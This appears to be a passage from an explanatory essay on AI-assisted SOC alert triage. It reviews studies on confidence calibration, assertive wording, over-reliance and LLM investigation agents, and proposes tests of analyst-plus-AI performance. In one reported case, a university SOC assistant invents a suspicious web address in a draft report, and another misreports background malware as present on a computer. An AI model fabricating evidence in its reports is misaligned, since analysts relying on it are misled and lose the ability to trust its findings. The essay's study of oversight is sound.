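A percentage can show finer differences than a level, but only if it is well calibrated, meaning about 90% of alerts scored at 90% are real. Calibration can fail when the base rate changes. Suppose a supplier calibrates a detector on test data in which half the cases are attacks. A score of 90% then means the evidence multiplies the odds of an attack by 9. In a SOC where one case in 1,000 is an attack, the same evidence gives a probability of only 0.9%, but the screen still shows 90%. Buyers therefore need to recalibrate the scores on their own data.

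*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) compared three ways of showing confidence, using two detection programs and a public network traffic dataset. A fixed cutoff stood in for the analyst's decision each time, and no analyst saw the displays. The 9% cutoff (1 ÷ 11) comes from the cost rule and assumes that a miss counts ten times as much as a false alarm. The table shows the results for the simpler program.

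| Display | Cutoff used in place of an analyst | Attacks missed | False alarms | Total cost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| **Label only** | 50% | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| **Raw confidence** | 70% | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| **Calibrated confidence with a recommendation** | 9% | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |

These numbers mostly show that a lower cutoff misses fewer attacks. The paper assumes that analysts wait for 70% when they see raw percentages and act at 9% when they see a recommendation, but an experiment on displays would need to test both assumptions. With the other program, the raw-confidence condition even cost slightly less than the label alone. The third display also had a rule to escalate uncertain alerts, but it could not change the outcome because it covered scores between 45% and 55%, already far above the cutoff. Chowdhury and Tanvir have designed a study with 40 people,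 which would be a much better test.

### Wording and explanations

*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) describes a simulation in which human participants sorted alerts with help from an AI tool that was sometimes misleading. They accepted its advice more often when the wording was assertive than when it was hedged. Long runs of high-confidence recommendations sped up a shift towards accepting nearly everything, while more varied confidence slowed it. Some participants who received bad advice early kept overriding the tool after it had improved.

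All of this is plausible, but the paper doesn't report the number of participants or any effect sizes, and not all of the participants were SOC analysts. Malamas and Koutras also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, with the same system behaviour, so it is hard to see how only some participants could have received a misleading recommendation early.

Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, found a similar effect of wording in 58 people who were not security analysts. Thirty-four judged emails and 24 judged network traffic, both alone and with a language model's help. They accepted the model's answers more readily when the answers sounded definite, whether or not they were right. Each person judged only three emails or two traffic samples with help, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A SOC could easily measure it by splitting its staff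 at random and showing both groups the same alerts, worded assertively for one group and hedged for the other.

Explanations can also persuade people without informing them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), which is mainly about language models that rely on other software, cites research on people showing that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with solving the problem alone. A paragraph explaining why a login looks suspicious may therefore do harm if the analyst would have to repeat the investigation to check it.

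Another approach is to give evidence for and against each possibility without a verdict. *ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 13 non-experts who classified network alerts. When the assistant picked out the most relevant data for them, their accuracy rose by 21.1% and they took 24% less time than when they saw everything. That is encouraging, but some of the gain may have come from having less to read. The paper's much larger results, on thousands of alerts, come from software agents simulating analysts. These agents accepted a suggestion whenever it raised their computed confidence, a simpler rule than people are likely to follow.

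### Links to the source

An analyst can check a claim fastest by looking at the record behind it. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) found how much this matters when they built a language-model assistant for a university SOC, which they describe in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*. Two of the researchers worked there as analysts during the 14-month study. At first, the assistant reported its database lookups as text. The text was correct, but analysts didn't accept it, and one repeated every lookup by hand. In more than four weeks, the analysts used the assistant on three tickets (the records of individual alerts).

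The researchers then had the software attach a screenshot of each page it had consulted. The language model could write only text, so it could not have invented the images. Analysts began using the assistant more, and in the last four weeks they ran 48% of tickets through it. In 90% of the tickets after the change, they kept at least some of its screenshots. Other things also changed in those months, including the layout of the reports, so the screenshots may not account for all of the increase in use.

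A screenshot proves that a lookup happened, but not that it was relevant. In one case, an alert linked to a known piece of malware as background reading. The assistant looked the malware up and reported it as if it were on the user's computer, and a genuine screenshot of that page would not have revealed the mistake.

### Asking for the analyst's judgment first

A system can withhold its answer until the analyst has given one. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance, but *ContextBuddy* cites evidence that people, especially experienced analysts, may then give good advice too little weight. The West Point cadets answered before seeing the AI's advice, so they may have followed wrong advice less often than they would have with a system that gives its answer immediately.

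Asking analysts for their own judgment first also takes time, because they have to investigate before getting any help. A SOC could do this for a random tenth of alerts. That would add little time and would produce a running record of how well analysts judge alerts alone, how often they change their minds, and whether the changes are improvements.

### How language models investigate alerts

Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov (2026) describe how such a system works in *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts*. The software starts with a vague alert ("Suspicious behaviour") and a short overview of the logs. A language model then chooses up to four prepared database queries, may write one of its own, and picks keywords for a text search. Ordinary software runs the searches. The model summarises the results, and a final step either returns a verdict of malicious, benign or uncertain, or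 requests one more round of searching.

Eilertsen and colleagues ran four small, inexpensive models 100 times each on logs from an attack. Given only the alert and the overview, no model labelled the attack malicious. With the searches, the models labelled it malicious in 81% to 100% of runs. The model that scored 100% also labelled the harmless logs "uncertain" every time, so its verdict would have saved an analyst no work on false alarms. The runs show how consistent the models are, but they all used one attack and one quiet period, so they provide little evidence of how the models would do on other attacks.

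*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested five common methods on a benchmark in which the system has to find its own evidence. Missed attacks were strongly associated with incomplete searches. Asking the model to review its work in the same conversation could add errors. In the paper's own design, the model states a conclusion, a separate process challenges it, and closing an alert requires stronger evidence. This design cut the share of attacks missed from 40.4% to 3.1%. No analysts took part, so the result applies only to the system.

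### What analysts ask for

*LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) is the longest record of working analysts using a language model. It covers 3,090 questions that 45 analysts at eSentire, which monitors other firms' networks, asked GPT-4 over ten months in 2023 and 2024. About 31% of the questions were about commands, typically what a line of code found on a computer would do. Another 22% asked for help with writing. Only about 4% asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious.

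CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025), a statement from the Australian science agency behind the research, interprets this as a preference for evidence over answers. The analysts may well have had that preference, but they also had little reason to ask for verdicts. GPT-4 had no access to the SOC's systems or the internet, and company rules barred analysts from giving it confidential data. Its explanations of commands also often pointed out suspicious behaviour, so an analyst could get something close to a verdict without asking for one.

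Use rose from fewer than 10 questions a day to more than 30, but 34 of the 45 analysts remained light users and one sent about 600 questions. Singh and colleagues did not measure whether the analysts became faster or more accurate. CSIRO plans a follow-up with two years of data.

### Reviewing a finished verdict

Newer systems search the logs themselves and give the analyst a finished report. The analyst then judges the evidence the system has selected instead of searching for it. If missed attacks come mainly from incomplete searches, the analyst is poorly placed to catch them, because the report doesn't include log entries the system didn't look for.

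At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues compared the assistant's drafts with what six experienced analysts filed on 108 tickets.

| Assistant's draft verdict | Tickets | What analysts did |
|---|---:|---|
| **Benign** | 38 | Changed none to malicious |
| **Uncertain** | 40 | Closed 26 as benign, left 12 uncertain and called 2 malicious |
| **Malicious** | 30 | Closed 7 as benign |

The analysts reused the draft's text, in whole or part, on 91% of tickets but agreed with its verdict on only 67%, so they weren't simply approving whatever they saw. They often had information that the assistant lacked, such as the base rate for a particular alarm. Fifteen of the uncertain drafts that they closed as benign came from one detection rule, which reacts to a tool that students at this university commonly run on their own devices. In another case, the assistant invented a suspicious web address,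 and an analyst discovered this by asking where it had come from.

Banstola and colleagues find this reassuring about over-trust, and for false alarms it is. The first row of the table is harder to interpret, because a missed attack would appear there as a benign draft that an analyst approved. All 38 drafts may have been right, but nobody checked them independently. The analysts also chose which tickets to give the assistant. By the end, one of them said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion."

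On 26 tickets, the analyst also deleted the assistant's stated uncertainty before filing the report. That is reasonable if the analyst has resolved the doubt, but later readers can't tell whether the analyst did. A report could keep both the assistant's verdict and the analyst's, with a line on why they differ.

Three of the analysts closed enough tickets for a comparison of times. They estimated that the assistant saved them 30% to 50% of their time, but the time the work took without it was also their own estimate. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), a separate study of 25 people who work in SOCs, found that over-reliance on these tools was a central concern.

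### The Pentagon's request as a specification

The Pentagon's September 2026 request for software to track missile and space threats asks for most of these features. The request, DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine*, requires confidence scores, transparent reasoning and data provenance (a record of where each piece of data came from). These are good requirements, but the request doesn't make them measurable. Its firm numbers cover only speed, data volume and software vulnerabilities. It sets no limit on missed threats or false alerts. It also sets no standard for how closely confidence scores must match the share of alerts that prove correct, so software could score every alert at 95% and still meet the five-second deadline.

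The request also calls for "high-confidence notifications" about objects close together when the data are degraded, although an accurate confidence score would often be low in those conditions. Suppliers get credit for showing that they have tested their models on realistic cases and improved on existing systems, but these tests are optional, and the request does not mention testing how well operators perform with the software. The document only invites short proposals, so DIU may well set stricter tests later.

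A measurable version might require that 75% to 95% of the alerts scored between 80% and 90% prove correct. With 200 such alerts, evaluators could estimate the true share to within about five percentage points. Missile-warning crews see enough launches to test scores this way for questions such as missile type or landing point. Nobody can test a score for an attack on North America this way, so the display shouldn't present one as if it were based on experience.

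### A test of the pair

A buyer wants to know whether analysts do better with the system than without it, and whether they do better than the system would alone. A test can answer both questions in five steps:

1. Collect cases with known answers. Include false alarms and attacks on which the system stays silent, and use more of both than would occur naturally.
2. Have each analyst judge a random half of the cases alone and the other half with the system. Run the system by itself on all of them.
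3. Give analysts as much time as they would have on a normal shift, and ask for a probability as well as a decision.
4. Count hits, false alarms and minutes for the analysts, the system and the pair. Count them separately for the cases the system got right and those it got wrong.
5. Check the calibration of the analysts' probabilities as well as the system's.

Because the test contains so many attacks, evaluators should recalculate precision for the base rate in real work.

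Suppose a SOC runs this test before and after upgrading its system, using 100 attacks and 900 harmless cases. The numbers are invented.

| | Attacks found | False alarms | Analysts' hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Analysts alone** | 75 | 60 | 100 |
| **Old system alone** | 80 | 90 | 0 |
| **Analysts with old system** | 88 | 45 | 90 |
| **New system alone** | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| **Analysts with new system** | 88 | 45 | 60 |

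The new system misses half as many attacks as the old one, but the analysts and the system together find no more than before. Step 4 shows why. Analysts accept 95% of the system's correct alarms in both tests. With the old system, they find 76 attacks this way, plus 12 of the 20 it missed, because they don't assume that no alarm means no attack. With the new system, they find 85.5 attacks on average from its alarms, but they have largely stopped looking when there is no alarm, and find only a quarter of the 10 it missed. The total is 88 in both tests.

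If the analysts had kept finding 60% of the attacks the system missed, the pair would have found 91 or 92. The upgrade did save 30 hours, which the SOC could spend checking a sample of the cases that raised no alarm. A manager who saw only the supplier's figures would have expected the SOC to find ten more attacks. The pair's hit rate alone would have made the upgrade seem to have no effect.

Ten attacks that the system misses are too few to measure how well analysts catch its misses, so the test needs more attacks that trigger no alarm. The overall result is also imprecise, since finding 88 of 100 attacks is compatible with a true hit rate of about 80% to 93%.

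### Seeding tests into live work

People know they are being tested in such an exercise, and they see far more attacks than usual, which by itself makes them less likely to miss one. Airports avoid part of this problem with threat image projection, in which software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or fails to respond, a message reveals that the image was a test.

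A SOC can do the same by replaying traces of a past attack in its live queue. If it seeded one attack a day and analysts caught 80 of the first 100, the true detection rate would probably be between 71% and 87%. Some seeded attacks should test how analysts respond to the system's mistakes. For example, a confidently worded draft could label the attack benign, or the traces could appear in the logs without an alert. Someone must keep a list of the seeded attacks so that nobody shuts down a server because of a test or dismisses a real attack as a test.

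Seeded images test only the person at the screen. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. A SOC likewise needs occasional exercises in which a hired team really breaks in, since these also test whether the sensors detect the break-in and whether anyone acts on the report.

Test alarms should not be seeded into live missile warning systems. In November 1979, test data on a live display at NORAD produced a false warning of an attack. Missile warning crews should practise on separate simulators with no connection to the operational screens.

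Systems that hide alerts from the operator also need testing. In *Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability*, Conklin, Gao and North (2026) propose software for submarine crews that would hold back low-value cyber alerts when the operator is busy, for instance while avoiding a torpedo. It would log every hidden alert and regularly make the operator review some of them. The idea is sensible, but Conklin and colleagues have not yet tested whether their measure of workload predicts how well anyone reviews alerts.

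### What training changes

The best evidence that training lasts comes from the lessons in frequency trees, which still helped people up to three months later. But an analyst who can work out how likely an alarm is to be true may still not check it properly on a busy night.

Training can also make people check automated advice more thoroughly. J. Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey (2008) had 24 people run a simulated industrial plant with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. Those who had experienced the aid's failures in training checked its later advice more thoroughly than those who had only heard that it could fail. But the training did not entirely stop people from following wrong advice, and the experiment did not test whether the habit of checking lasted for months.

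Working with a language model may also teach people something. In the study by Tariq and colleagues, people who first judged emails with the model's help did better when they then worked alone, but this was on three emails each and within the same session of about half an hour. *Trusting the Tool* cites contrary work, in which fluent help from a language model left people feeling that they understood a lot when they had learned the least.

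None of these studies tracked working analysts for a year, so they don't show whether training still affects how analysts treat alarms long afterwards. An employer could measure how long the effect lasts by running a randomised trial like the one West Point could run and giving both groups seeded cases every few months. If the difference between the groups fades after three months, the employer would need to repeat the course then.
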